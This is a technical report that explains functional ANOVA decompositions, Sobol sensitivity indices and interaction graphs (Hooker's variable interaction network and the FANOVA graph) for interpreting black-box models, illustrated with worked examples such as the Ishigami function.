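# Functional ANOVA and interaction graphs for explaining black-box models

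## What it means for two inputs to interact in a model

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposes a function of several inputs into a sum of a constant, one function for each input, and further functions for pairs and larger groups of inputs that act jointly. An interaction graph shows these joint effects, with a dot for each input and a line between two dots when the function contains a joint effect of those two inputs. Statisticians and engineers first used the decomposition on experiments and computer simulations. Since the early 2000s, researchers have also applied it to the prediction functions that machine-learning programs fit to data.

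Such a function is often a black-box model. We can give it inputs and observe its output, but the explanation does not use its inner workings, which may be thousands of decision trees or millions of neural-network weights. Enouen and Liu (2026), in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, use the word "explainability" only for this study of a finished model, not for building a readable model from the start. Their survey mostly covers data whose inputs mean something on their own, such as a person's age or the size of a house. A single pixel means very little on its own, so a curve of its effect would not be very informative.

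### Averages over the inputs

*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Molnar's online textbook, gives two small tables of predicted house prices. Here the tables serve as two alternative models with the same two inputs.

| Location | Size | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

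Model A's average prediction for a big house depends on what share of big houses are in good locations, which the table doesn't show. To compute the average, an analyst has to supply an input distribution, meaning a probability distribution over the inputs. Suppose for now that the four kinds of house are equally common.

The expectation of the output is its average over the input distribution, which is 225,000 for Model A. A conditional expectation averages only the houses that share a given input value, which gives 275,000 for big houses and 175,000 for small ones. If only the size is known, this average is the guess at the output with the lowest mean squared error. For this reason, mathematicians treat conditional expectation as a projection, as *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) does. The variance is the average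 squared distance from the expectation. With prices in thousands, Model A's four outputs are 75, 25, 25 and 75 away from 225, so the variance is 3,125.

Two functions are orthogonal when their product averages to zero over the input distribution. In Model A, size moves the price 50 thousand above or below the average, and location moves it 25 thousand above or below. The product of the two effects is +1,250 for two of the houses and −1,250 for the other two, so it averages to zero. Because the effects are orthogonal, their variances, 2,500 for size and 625 for location, add up to the whole model's variance of 3,125. Size therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in Model A's prices, with no overlap to divide between the two inputs.

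### Additive functions and interactions

Model A is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of single inputs. Making a small house big adds 100,000 to the prediction wherever the house stands. A sum of functions of separate groups of inputs is also called additive, and a function can be additive in one input while the others interact with each other. Additivity in one input is useful because the curve for that input then describes its effect completely, whatever the values of the others, as Friedman (2024) points out in *Function Trees*.

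Model B is not additive, because extra size is worth 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one. Molnar starts from the small house in the bad location and adds a bonus of 100,000 for being both big and well placed. If we start from the overall average instead, the best additive approximation misses each of the four prices by 25,000, with two too low and two too high. The value assigned to the interaction therefore depends on the reference point, but the interaction is present whichever one we choose, since no sum of a size function and a location function reproduces Model B.

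For functions of many inputs, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, put the idea this way: two inputs interact if the change in output that follows from changing one of them depends on the value of the other. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, state the equivalent condition for the absence of an interaction. Inputs xᵢ and xⱼ do not interact in f if

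f(x) = g(x without xᵢ) + h(x without xⱼ)

for some functions g and h. Both g and h may be as complicated as they like in the remaining inputs. For a smooth function there is also a test by calculus: the pair interacts if the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ differs from zero somewhere that the input distribution reaches.

Sorokina and colleagues give the example sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃. Neither term depends on both x₂ and x₃, so x₂ and x₃ do not interact, even though each interacts with x₁.

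The definition extends to larger groups of inputs. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ have no three-way interaction if the function is a sum of three functions, each of which leaves out at least one of these inputs. For example, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has every pairwise interaction but no three-way one, while x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃ has a three-way interaction. A three-way interaction also requires all three pairs to interact, because if one pair did not, the function would be a sum of two functions that each leave out one input of that pair.

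Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale of the output. The function exp(x₁ + x₂) contains an interaction, but its logarithm, x₁ + x₂, does not. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, simulated 1,000 outcomes from a noisy version of this function and fitted a regression with a product term on each scale. The product term was significant on the original scale but indistinguishable from zero on the log scale (−0.018, standard error 0.031).

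Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable when some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. In a lung cancer study they use as an example, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people with neither exposure, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times, and people with both had 43.1 times. Adding the excess risks would give 30.9, and the data did not depart significantly from that. Multiplying the risks would give 221.3, far above what the study found. The same data therefore show no clear interaction on the additive scale but a strong negative one on the multiplicative scale. Explaining a classifier involves a similar choice of scale, because a model that is additive in log-odds is generally not additive in probability.

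Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes. In another study that Berrington de González and Cox cite, one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and 0.67 times the risk among obese women. Such a change of scale can't turn an increase into a decrease, so it can't remove this interaction. Berrington de González and Cox warn against counting only such reversals as real interactions, because that would overlook important interactions that a change of scale can remove.

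### When every single-input curve is flat

The simplest function in which one input reverses the effect of the other is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The output is +1 when the inputs have the same sign and −1 otherwise.

When x₁ is fixed at +1, the output is +1 or −1 depending on x₂, and its average is 0. The average is also 0 when x₁ is fixed at −1. A plot of the average output against x₁ is therefore a flat line, and so is the plot for x₂. An input that the model ignored would produce the same plot. Yet flipping the sign of either input always flips the sign of the output, and the two inputs together determine the output completely. The function has variance 1, all of which comes from the interaction.

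This function is exclusive-or (XOR), up to how its values are coded. Less extreme versions occur in ordinary problems. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, found that longitude and latitude were of limited use alone for predicting house prices but highly predictive in combination with the remaining inputs, because both are needed to specify a location. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, describes a hypothetical model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If each amount accounts for little of the output's variance by itself but the pair accounts for much more, that would suggest that the output depends mainly on compounds containing both elements.

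Suppose f = x₁x₂x₃, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaging over x₃ gives 0 for every combination of x₁ and x₂, so even a plot of the average output against two inputs is flat. The inputs x₁ and x₂ still interact under the definition above, because the effect of changing x₁ depends on x₂, but they interact only in combination with x₃. A search that uses only averaged two-input surfaces will miss this interaction.

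The line is also flat partly because of the input distribution. If x₂ is +1 ninety per cent of the time, the average output at a given x₁ is 0.8x₁, so the line slopes even though the function has not changed. Friedman calls such an averaged curve a "nominal" dependence because it mixes the properties of the function with those of the distribution. The curve's shape depends on the function alone only when the input (or group of inputs) does not interact with the rest, and even then its height can depend on the distribution.

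### Interaction is not correlation

Interaction is a property of the function, while correlation, like any statistical dependence, is a property of the inputs, so either can occur without the other. For instance, the two signs in the last example are independent but interact as strongly as two inputs can.

For the opposite case, suppose that in Model A big houses mostly stand in good locations: 40 per cent of houses are big and well placed, 40 per cent are small and badly placed, and each remaining kind makes up 10 per cent. The average gap between big and small houses grows from 100,000 to 130,000, because big houses now tend to have better locations too. The model is still additive, but the size and location effects are no longer orthogonal. They tend to be high together, so their product averages 750 (with effects again in thousands) instead of zero, and the total variance rises to 4,625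 although the two separate variances still add up to 3,125.

The literature sometimes uses "interaction" to mean statistical dependence between variables rather than non-additivity in a function. Jakulin and Bratko (2004), in *Testing the Significance of Attribute Interactions*, define interactions as irreducible dependencies among the attributes in a data set, which they draw as an "interaction graph". Under this definition, two attributes interact if one carries information about the other. Jakulin and Bratko treat the outcome as another attribute and measure a three-way interaction as the information two inputs together give about the outcome, minus the sum of what each gives alone. The two usages agree on the XOR function, where each input alone gives no information and the pair gives one bit. They disagree on the sum of two independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.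 Each sign alone gives half a bit about the sum and the pair gives one and a half bits, so the measured interaction is half a bit even though the function is additive. Sorokina and colleagues note in a footnote that their concept of interaction is "completely unrelated" to the dependence of variable distributions. This report uses "interaction" in their sense throughout.

That footnote is right about whether an interaction exists, but measuring one is less straightforward. König and colleagues construct a case in which the effects of interaction and correlation cancel. Let the outcome be X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1. With c = 0 and uncorrelated inputs, each input alone explains half the variance of the outcome and the two together explain all of it. The same is true with c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5. The interaction makes the two inputs explain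 more together than the sum of what each explains alone, but the correlation makes them partly redundant, which exactly offsets this. Knowing only how well each set of inputs predicts the outcome is therefore not enough to distinguish the additive case from the one with an interaction.

When inputs are strongly correlated, several different functions may also fit the data equally well. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the data, then x₁x₂ and x₁² agree on every row, and a learning program has no evidence for choosing between them. Friedman and Popescu warn that, for this reason, even a highly accurate model may contain interactions that are absent from the relationship it was meant to capture.

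### Where the decomposition came from

*High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher's work on the analysis of variance in 1921. *Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2016) illustrates the classical version with a table of potato yields for three fertilizers and four varieties. Each yield is the sum of a grand mean of 123, an effect of the fertilizer, an effect of the variety, and a remainder, which is the interaction. *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (Hoeffding, 1948) studied statistics that average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample, and the decomposition of a function of independent random inputs now carries Hoeffding's name. Ilya Sobol' came to the decomposition from numerical integration, in a Russian book of 1969. His *On sensitivity estimation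 for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), which appeared in English in 1993, proved a theorem on splitting a function into "summands of different dimensions" and added a Monte Carlo algorithm, which uses random sampling. Sobol' later judged the algorithm to be the main breakthrough, because it estimates the importance of inputs from the function's values alone, which are the only information available from a black-box model. In 2004 Giles Hooker brought the decomposition into machine learning with a method that draws a model's interactions as a network. Hoeffding and Sobol' had both assumed independent inputs, which *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) still lists as a major limitation of the importance measures built on their work.

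## Splitting a function into main effects and interactions when inputs are independent

We can split the same function into a constant, single-input effects and joint effects in many ways. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, demonstrate the problem with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. For example, the function AND, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, can be written in the following four ways, where OR is 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR is 1 if exactly one is.

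| Version | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | none | none | AND |
| B | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | −OR |
| C | 0 | ½x₁ | ½x₂ | −½ XOR |
| D | ¼ | ½(x₁ − ½) | ½(x₂ − ½) | +¼ if the inputs are equal, −¼ if they differ |

Every version gives the correct output for all four combinations of inputs. But someone who saw only version A would conclude that neither input has any effect by itself, while someone who saw only version B would conclude that each input raises the output by 1 and that the joint effect is negative. The versions differ because we can add any function of x₁ to the effect of x₁ and subtract it from the joint effect without changing any prediction.

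In version D, the joint effect averages to zero over either input if its two values are equally likely. Written the same way, OR has a constant of ¾, the same single-input effects as version D, and a joint effect of −¼ if the inputs are equal and +¼ if they differ. Once we take out the single-input effects, the interactions in AND and OR are both multiples of XOR, even though AND and OR look like different kinds of interaction. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, although they have opposite signs.

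The same ambiguity affects the product terms that statisticians add to regressions. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two single-input effects and an interaction, but it also equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which seems to have only an interaction. An analyst therefore can't read the strength of an effect from a formula or a fitted model without a rule for splitting the function. The functional ANOVA's rule is to keep in each joint effect only what functions of fewer inputs cannot reproduce.

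### The components

Suppose f has d independent inputs and a finite variance. The functional ANOVA has one component for each subset of the inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, x₂, …, x_d)

The first sum runs over single inputs, the next over pairs, and so on. We compute the components in order of size. The constant is the average output, f₀ = E[f]. For a main effect, we fix one input, average over all the others and subtract the constant:

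fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀

For a pair, we fix both inputs, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and both main effects:

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

In general, for a set S of inputs with values x_S,

f_S(x_S) = E[f | x_S] − (the sum of f_T over all strict subsets T of S)

Because the inputs are independent, fixing some of them does not change the distribution of the others. The conditional expectation E[f | x_S] therefore equals the partial dependence, which is the average prediction when we fix the inputs in S and draw the rest from their own distribution.

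An equivalent formula gives each component directly from these averages. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, state it as

f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) E[f | x_T]

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is an inclusion-exclusion formula, like the one for counting the members of overlapping groups. For a pair it becomes

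fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + E[f]

For the AND of two independent binary inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the interaction component at (1, 1) is 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼, as in version D.

The recursive and alternating formulas give the same components. Rearranging the recursion shows that E[f | x_T] is the sum of the components for all subsets of T. When these sums are substituted into the alternating formula, the component for a strict subset U of S appears once for every T with U ⊆ T ⊆ S. Half of these appearances have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so they cancel and only f_S remains.

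### Why the components are orthogonal

If we average any component f_S other than the constant over one of its own inputs and hold the others fixed, the result is zero. SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list this property as the "vanishing conditions". *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) proves it by induction on the size of S, but a shorter proof uses the inclusion-exclusion formula. For any input j in S, we can pair each subset T of S that leaves out j with T ∪ {j}. The two terms in each pair have opposite signs, and averaging E[f | x_T, xⱼ] over xⱼ gives E[f | x_T], so they cancel.

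Components for different sets of inputs are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over the input distribution. To see why, let S and T be two different sets. At least one input j belongs to only one of them, say S. We can first average f_S f_T over xⱼ with all other inputs fixed. During this step, f_T is constant because it does not depend on xⱼ, and f_S averages to zero. The product therefore averages to zero over the full input distribution.

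Both arguments require independence because each averages over a single input without changing the distribution of the others. When inputs are correlated, this step is no longer valid, and the components defined by the recursion are generally not orthogonal.

The zero-mean property also makes the decomposition unique, as *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017) notes. Suppose the components of another split of f all have this property. If we average that split over every input outside S, each component that contains one of those inputs vanishes, leaving the sum of the components for subsets of S. That sum must equal E[f | x_S], so the components satisfy the recursion and are the same as before. Sobol′ took the zero-mean property as the definition and derived the averages from it.

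In the regression example, if both inputs have mean zero, the zero-mean rule gives the decomposition x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ rather than (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. If both inputs had mean −1, it would give the product form, and the main effects would be zero.

### Dividing the variance

Subtract f₀ from both sides of the decomposition, square, and average over the inputs. The left side becomes the variance of f. On the right, the average of every product of two different components is zero, so only the squares survive:

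Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S)

where the sum runs over all non-empty sets S. A Sobol index is one of these variances as a share of the total, S_S = Var(f_S)/Var(f). The indices are never negative and they add up to 1. A first-order index Sᵢ belongs to a main effect, and higher-order indices such as Sᵢⱼ belong to interactions.

For AND with equally likely inputs, the two main effects and the interaction each have variance 1/16, so each has a Sobol index of one third. If each input equals 1 with probability 0.9, the interaction's index falls to about 5 per cent and each main effect's rises to about 47 per cent. A Sobol index, like an averaged curve, therefore depends on both the function and the input distribution.

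An input may matter through its main effect or through any of its interactions. The total index of xᵢ adds up the indices of all components that contain xᵢ:

Sᵢ(total) = Sᵢ + Σ Sᵢⱼ + Σ Sᵢⱼₖ + …

The first-order index of an input xᵢ is the share of the variance that we expect to remove by learning xᵢ alone. The total index is the share that we expect to remain if we learn every input except xᵢ. If the first-order index is zero, the main effect is flat, but the function may still depend on xᵢ through interactions. A total index of zero means that the function does not depend on xᵢ at all, apart from cases of probability zero.

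We can estimate both indices without computing the components themselves. For the first-order index, we draw a random input point, then a second point with the same xᵢ but newly drawn values for every other input, and multiply the two outputs. The average of this product over many trials, minus f₀², estimates the variance of the main effect. For the total index, we redraw only xᵢ and take half the squared change in the output. Components that do not contain xᵢ cancel in the difference, so the average estimates the variance of the components that do. With N starting points, we can estimate all d total indices from N(d + 1) evaluations by changing each input in turn at each point.

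The total indices usually add up to more than 1, since a pairwise interaction counts toward two inputs and a three-way interaction toward three. Their sum is therefore the average number of inputs in a component, weighted by variance. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use this average, the "mean dimension", to summarize how complicated a function is. It is 1 for an additive function and d for a function consisting entirely of a d-way interaction.

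### The Ishigami function

Ishigami and Homma introduced the following function in 1990, and researchers still use it to test methods of sensitivity analysis:

f(x) = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁)

The inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. Three averages are enough to compute the main effects and interactions: sin(x₁) averages 0, sin²(x₂) averages ½, and x₃⁴ averages π⁴/5, or about 19.48.

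The constant is f₀ = 7 × ½ = 3.5. When we fix x₁ and average over the other two inputs, we get (1 + 0.1 × π⁴/5) sin(x₁) + 3.5, so the main effect of x₁ is about 2.948 sin(x₁). The main effect of x₂ is 7 sin²(x₂) − 3.5. When we fix x₃, both terms that contain sin(x₁) average to zero, so the average output is 3.5 for every value of x₃ and the main effect of x₃ is zero.

For the pair (x₁, x₃), averaging over x₂ gives sin(x₁) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁) + 3.5. After we subtract the constant and the main effect of x₁, what remains is

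f₁₃(x₁, x₃) = 0.1 (x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin(x₁)

This averages to zero over x₁ because the sine does, and over x₃ because the bracket does. The constant, the two main effects and f₁₃ add up to f, so the other components are zero.

Because sin²(x₁) averages ½, the main effect of x₁ has variance ½ × 2.948², or about 4.346. The main effect of x₂ is −3.5 cos(2x₂), which has variance ½ × 3.5² = 6.125. The variance of the interaction is ½ × 0.1² times the variance of x₃⁴. The variance of x₃⁴ is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25, or about 674.7, so the interaction has variance 3.374.

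| Component | Formula | Variance | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.948 sin(x₁) | 4.346 | 0.314 |
| x₂ | 7 sin²(x₂) − 3.5 | 6.125 | 0.442 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁, x₃) | 0.1 (x₃⁴ − 19.48) sin(x₁) | 3.374 | 0.244 |
| Total | | 13.845 | 1 |

These agree with the exact values that GEMSEO, a software library for engineering design, lists for the function. The total indices are 0.558 for x₁, 0.442 for x₂ and 0.244 for x₃, and their sum, the mean dimension, is 1.24.

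x₃ has no main effect but still accounts for a quarter of the variance because it changes the amplitude of the part of the output that depends on x₁. This part is a sine wave that runs between −1 and 1 when x₃ = 0, and between about −10.7 and 10.7 when x₃ = π or −π. Moving x₃ away from 0 raises the output where sin(x₁) is positive and lowers it where sin(x₁) is negative, and these changes cancel when averaged over the whole range of x₁.

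*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008) treats x₃ as an input that the analyst cannot observe. The output then looks like a function of x₁ and x₂ plus noise with variance 6.75 sin²(x₁). This variance is zero at x₁ = 0 and largest at x₁ = ±π/2. Its average over x₁, 3.37, is the variance of the interaction between x₁ and x₃.

An analyst who ranked the inputs by first-order index alone might decide to hold x₃ constant. Sobol′ proved that fixing an input at any value produces a mean squared error whose share of the variance is at least that input's total index. For x₃ the error is therefore at least 24 per cent of the variance, and it is 38 per cent if x₃ is fixed at 0, which looks like the natural choice.

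The lack of a main effect for x₃ also depends on the range of x₁. If x₁ ran only from 0 to π, its sine would never be negative, so a larger x₃⁴ would never lower the output. The first-order index of x₃ would then be about 0.26, and the index of its interaction with x₁ would fall to 0.06.

### How many components matter

A function of d inputs has 2^d components, one for each subset of the inputs. The Ishigami function has three inputs and therefore 8 components, half of which are zero. A function of 20 inputs has 1,048,576 components, but only 20 are main effects and 190 are pairwise interactions. These two kinds are also the ones we can plot, main effects as curves and pairwise interactions as surfaces.

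It is therefore convenient if low-order components suffice, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Experimenters have long relied on the "sparsity-of-effects principle" (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*), which holds that main effects and low-order interactions usually drive most of the response. Sobol′ reports that the chemist Herschel Rabitz suggested something similar about mathematical models, and shows how to check it. If we drop every component with more than L inputs, the mean squared error, as a share of the variance, is exactly 1 minus the sum of the indices of the components we keep. Because the components are orthogonal, no other sum of functions of at most L inputs has a smaller error.

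One of Sobol′'s examples is a product of eight factors, one for each input, in which two inputs are much more influential than the other six. Each factor varies around an average of 1, so most of the variance comes from changing one factor while the others stay near 1. Main effects account for 78 per cent of the variance, pairwise interactions for another 20 per cent, and the other 219 components for about 2 per cent. If the factors averaged zero instead, all the variance would come from the eight-way interaction.

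Trained models often seem to be simple in this sense. Ferrere and colleagues fitted a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees to each of six data sets, then approximated the predictions using either main effects alone or main effects and pairwise interactions. They used a version of the decomposition that allows for correlated inputs. The approximations reproduced between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance in the predictions. On superconductor data with 81 inputs, main effects alone reproduced 86 per cent for the trees and 89 per cent for the network. The remainder combines any higher-order effects with errors in estimating the low-order ones, so it does not measure the higher-order effects precisely.

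Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The network's scores for the ten digits, before it converts them to probabilities, had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. With a mean dimension of 2, components of 100 or more pixels can carry at most about 1 per cent of the variance. However, the calculation treats pixels as independent, while neighbouring pixels in real digits are not, so the results cover many images that don't look like handwritten digits.

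*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) gives a less favourable example, in which the inputs are the weights of a network rather than the data it receives. Analog hardware stores each weight with a random error, and the paper examines how these errors affect the accuracy of an image classifier with 174,128 weights. After indices too small to distinguish from noise were removed, the first-order indices added up to only 0.28. According to the paper, substantial interactions are likely. But the screening can also remove many small, genuine main effects. On a test function with 1,000 inputs, whose first-order indices add up to 0.35, the same rule kept a total of 0.15 with 10,000 samples and 0.29 with 100,000. Some of the remaining 72 per cent of the variance in the classifier's accuracy may therefore come from main effects.

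Keeping every positive estimate would not solve this problem. With 1,000 samples of the test function, the positive estimates added up to 4.37, more than four times the largest possible value, because hundreds of small errors accumulated.

### Fixing the other inputs instead of averaging

The anchored decomposition replaces each average with a single evaluation of the function. The analyst chooses a reference point c, called the anchor, and sets every input outside the group of interest to its value at c. For a function of two inputs, the constant is f(c₁, c₂), the main effect of x₁ is f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, c₂), and the interaction is

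f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, x₂) + f(c₁, c₂)

This is the same inclusion-exclusion formula, with evaluations in place of expectations. Every component is zero whenever one of its inputs equals that input's anchor value. The bonus of 100,000 in Model B is such an interaction, anchored at the small house in the bad location.

The anchored version doesn't require an input distribution, independent inputs or finite variance. The function only has to be defined at every point that combines values from x and c, as Mase and colleagues point out. Each main effect at a given point takes two evaluations, which helps when a simulation is slow. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* recommends the anchored version especially for functions with a very large or infinite number of inputs, where an evaluation can change only finitely many of them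 from a default.

The results depend heavily on the anchor, though. With all three inputs of the Ishigami function anchored at 0, the components are the three terms of the formula, and x₃ has no main effect. If we move the anchor for x₁ to π/2, x₃ acquires a main effect of 0.1 x₃⁴. Anchored components are also generally not orthogonal, so their variances need not add up to the variance of the function. With the anchor at 0, the three variances are 0.5, 6.125 and 5.271, which add up to 11.90, while the function's variance is 13.84. The missing 1.95 comes from the positive correlation between sin(x₁) and 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁).

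*Data-driven Kriging models based on FANOVA-decomposition* (Muehlenstaedt, Roustant and colleagues, 2010) describes the anchored decomposition as a functional ANOVA whose input distribution puts all its probability on one point, the anchor. Like any other choice of input distribution, this affects the sizes of the components, but it does not change which inputs interact. If f is the sum of a function that does not depend on xᵢ and another that does not depend on xⱼ, every component that contains both inputs is zero in either decomposition. Conversely, if all those components are zero, we can group the remaining ones into such a sum.

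## Drawing interactions as a graph

Even when a function has far too many components to list, a graph of its interactions needs only one node for each input and at most one edge for each pair of inputs. Hooker's 2004 method draws such a graph, called the variable interaction network, for a trained model. In 2010, Muehlenstaedt and colleagues proposed a weighted version, the FANOVA (functional ANOVA) graph, for slow computer simulations.

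### Hooker's variable interaction network

Hooker scores each set S of inputs by the error of the best approximation to f by a sum of functions that each leave out at least one input of S. Here the error is the mean squared error. For the pair x₁ and x₂, the approximation has the form g(x without x₁) + h(x without x₂), so the two inputs cannot interact in it. The score is zero if the inputs in S have no joint interaction.

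When the inputs are independent, we can write the score in terms of the components. A function is a sum of the required kind exactly when none of its components contains all of S. Because the components are orthogonal, the best approximation keeps every component of f that does not contain S and drops the others. The error is the variance of what it drops:

score(S) = Σ Var(f_T), summed over all sets T that contain S

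*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* credits Hooker with this quantity, under the name "superset importance", and interprets it as a probability. Suppose we pick one component at random, with probability equal to its Sobol index. The score of S, as a share of the total variance, is the probability that this component contains every input in S.

A component that contains x₁, x₂ and x₃ also contains x₁ and x₂, so the score cannot rise as the set grows. If a pair has a score of zero, every larger set that contains the pair also has a score of zero, and a search can skip all of them. Under this pruning rule, a search starts with the pairs, goes on to the triples whose three pairs all interact, and continues in the same way with larger groups.

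Hooker tested the method on a function of ten inputs, which Sorokina and colleagues later used as well:

f(x) = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

The ten inputs form 1,013 groups of two or more, and one input, x₆, has no effect. If we could compute every score exactly, testing the 45 pairs would reveal 11 interactions: three among x₁, x₂ and x₃, six among x₇, x₈, x₉ and x₁₀, and the pairs (x₃, x₅) and (x₂, x₇). The only triples with three interacting pairs, and so the only ones to test, are {1, 2, 3} and the four within {7, 8, 9, 10}. All five interact, which leaves one group of four to test, {7, 8, 9, 10}, and no group of five. So 51 tests are enough to settle all 1,013 groups.

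The number of tests the rule avoids depends on how many pairs interact. If they all do, the rule excludes no three-way interactions. Sorokina and colleagues expect few tests of higher-order interactions in practice because complex interactions are rare in real data, although they name the kin8nm data set as an exception.

The pruning rule applies to the score, not to the variance of a single component. In the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃ with random signs, every two-way component is zero. Each pair's score is still positive because it includes the variance of the three-way component, so the search continues.

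More recent methods also screen interactions before modeling them. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) removes unnecessary interactions before converting a black-box model into a functional ANOVA model. The converted model can then include higher-order interactions without requiring too much computation.

Hooker's formulas assume independent inputs, which real data rarely have. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, point out that an analyst can still use this kind of decomposition by computing the averages as if the inputs were independent, for instance by averaging over each input separately. The resulting graph describes the model under that artificial distribution.

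*REPID* (2022) notes that Hooker's network shows which interactions are present, but not how strong they are or how they influence the prediction.

### The FANOVA graph

The FANOVA graph also shows how strong the interactions are. It has one node for each input and an edge between xᵢ and xⱼ if at least one non-zero component contains both. That component may be their pairwise interaction or a higher-order one.

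The weight of the edge is the total interaction index, which adds up the variances of all components that contain the pair:

Dᵢⱼ = Σ Var(f_S), summed over all sets S that contain both i and j

The total interaction index is Hooker's score for a pair and the counterpart of the total index of a single input. If a function has no interactions beyond pairs, the index equals the variance of the pairwise component, as Roustant (2012) remarks in *Block-Additive kernels and other contributions in computer experiments*. The Ishigami function's graph, for example, has a single edge, between x₁ and x₃, with weight 3.374.

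An equivalent definition does not use higher-order components. We fix every input except xᵢ and xⱼ, which leaves a function of two inputs, and compute the variance of its interaction. Then we average this variance over the values of the fixed inputs. Muehlenstaedt and colleagues defined their edge weights this way. *Total interaction index*, a later paper by Jana Fruth, Olivier Roustant and Sonja Kuhnt, shows that the result equals the sum above.

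When all inputs except xᵢ and xⱼ are held fixed, f becomes a two-input function. Its interaction is the sum of all components of f that contain both xᵢ and xⱼ, evaluated at the fixed values. Because the components are orthogonal, the average square of this sum is the sum of their variances. The edge between xᵢ and xⱼ is therefore absent only if the two-input function is additive for almost every choice of the other inputs.

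Muehlenstaedt and colleagues also give each node a weight for its main effect. The accompanying software package, documented in *Building Kriging Models from FANOVA Graphs* (Fruth, Muehlenstaedt and colleagues, 2020), draws thicker lines for larger total interaction indices and thicker circles for larger main effects. In the graph of Hooker's test function, neither x₄ nor x₆ has an edge, so without node weights they would look the same, even though the output depends on x₄ and not on x₆.

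### One function for each clique

A clique is a group of nodes in which every two share an edge, and no node outside the group shares an edge with all of them. An isolated node is a clique by itself. The graph of Hooker's test function has six cliques: {1, 2, 3}, {3, 5}, {2, 7}, {7, 8, 9, 10}, {4} and {6}.

Muehlenstaedt and colleagues show that f is a constant plus one function for each clique, each depending only on the inputs in its clique. Every two inputs of a nonzero component share an edge, so some clique contains all of that component's inputs. We can assign each nonzero component to one such clique and add up the components in each clique. For Hooker's function, this recovers the five terms of the formula, up to constants and terms in single inputs, plus a function of x₆ that is zero.

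When cliques overlap, we have to assign each component to only one clique. The input x₃ belongs to both {1, 2, 3} and {3, 5}, so its main effect could go to either. The preprint defines the function for a clique as the sum of all components inside it, which counts the main effect of x₃ twice. This error doesn't affect the theorem, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will get wrong values for overlapping cliques.

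Muehlenstaedt and colleagues drew the graph because of the theorem. They wanted to replace a slow simulation with Kriging, a statistical method that predicts the output at new points from a limited number of runs. Standard Kriging implicitly allows all inputs to interact. If the graph has several small cliques, the analyst can instead build the prediction as a sum of functions with fewer inputs each. These functions are easier to learn from the same number of runs.

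### What depends on the input distribution

Two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ have no edge between them exactly when f is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on xᵢ and a function that doesn't depend on xⱼ. This condition doesn't involve averages, and the input distribution matters only because changing f on a set of inputs with probability zero doesn't change the components.

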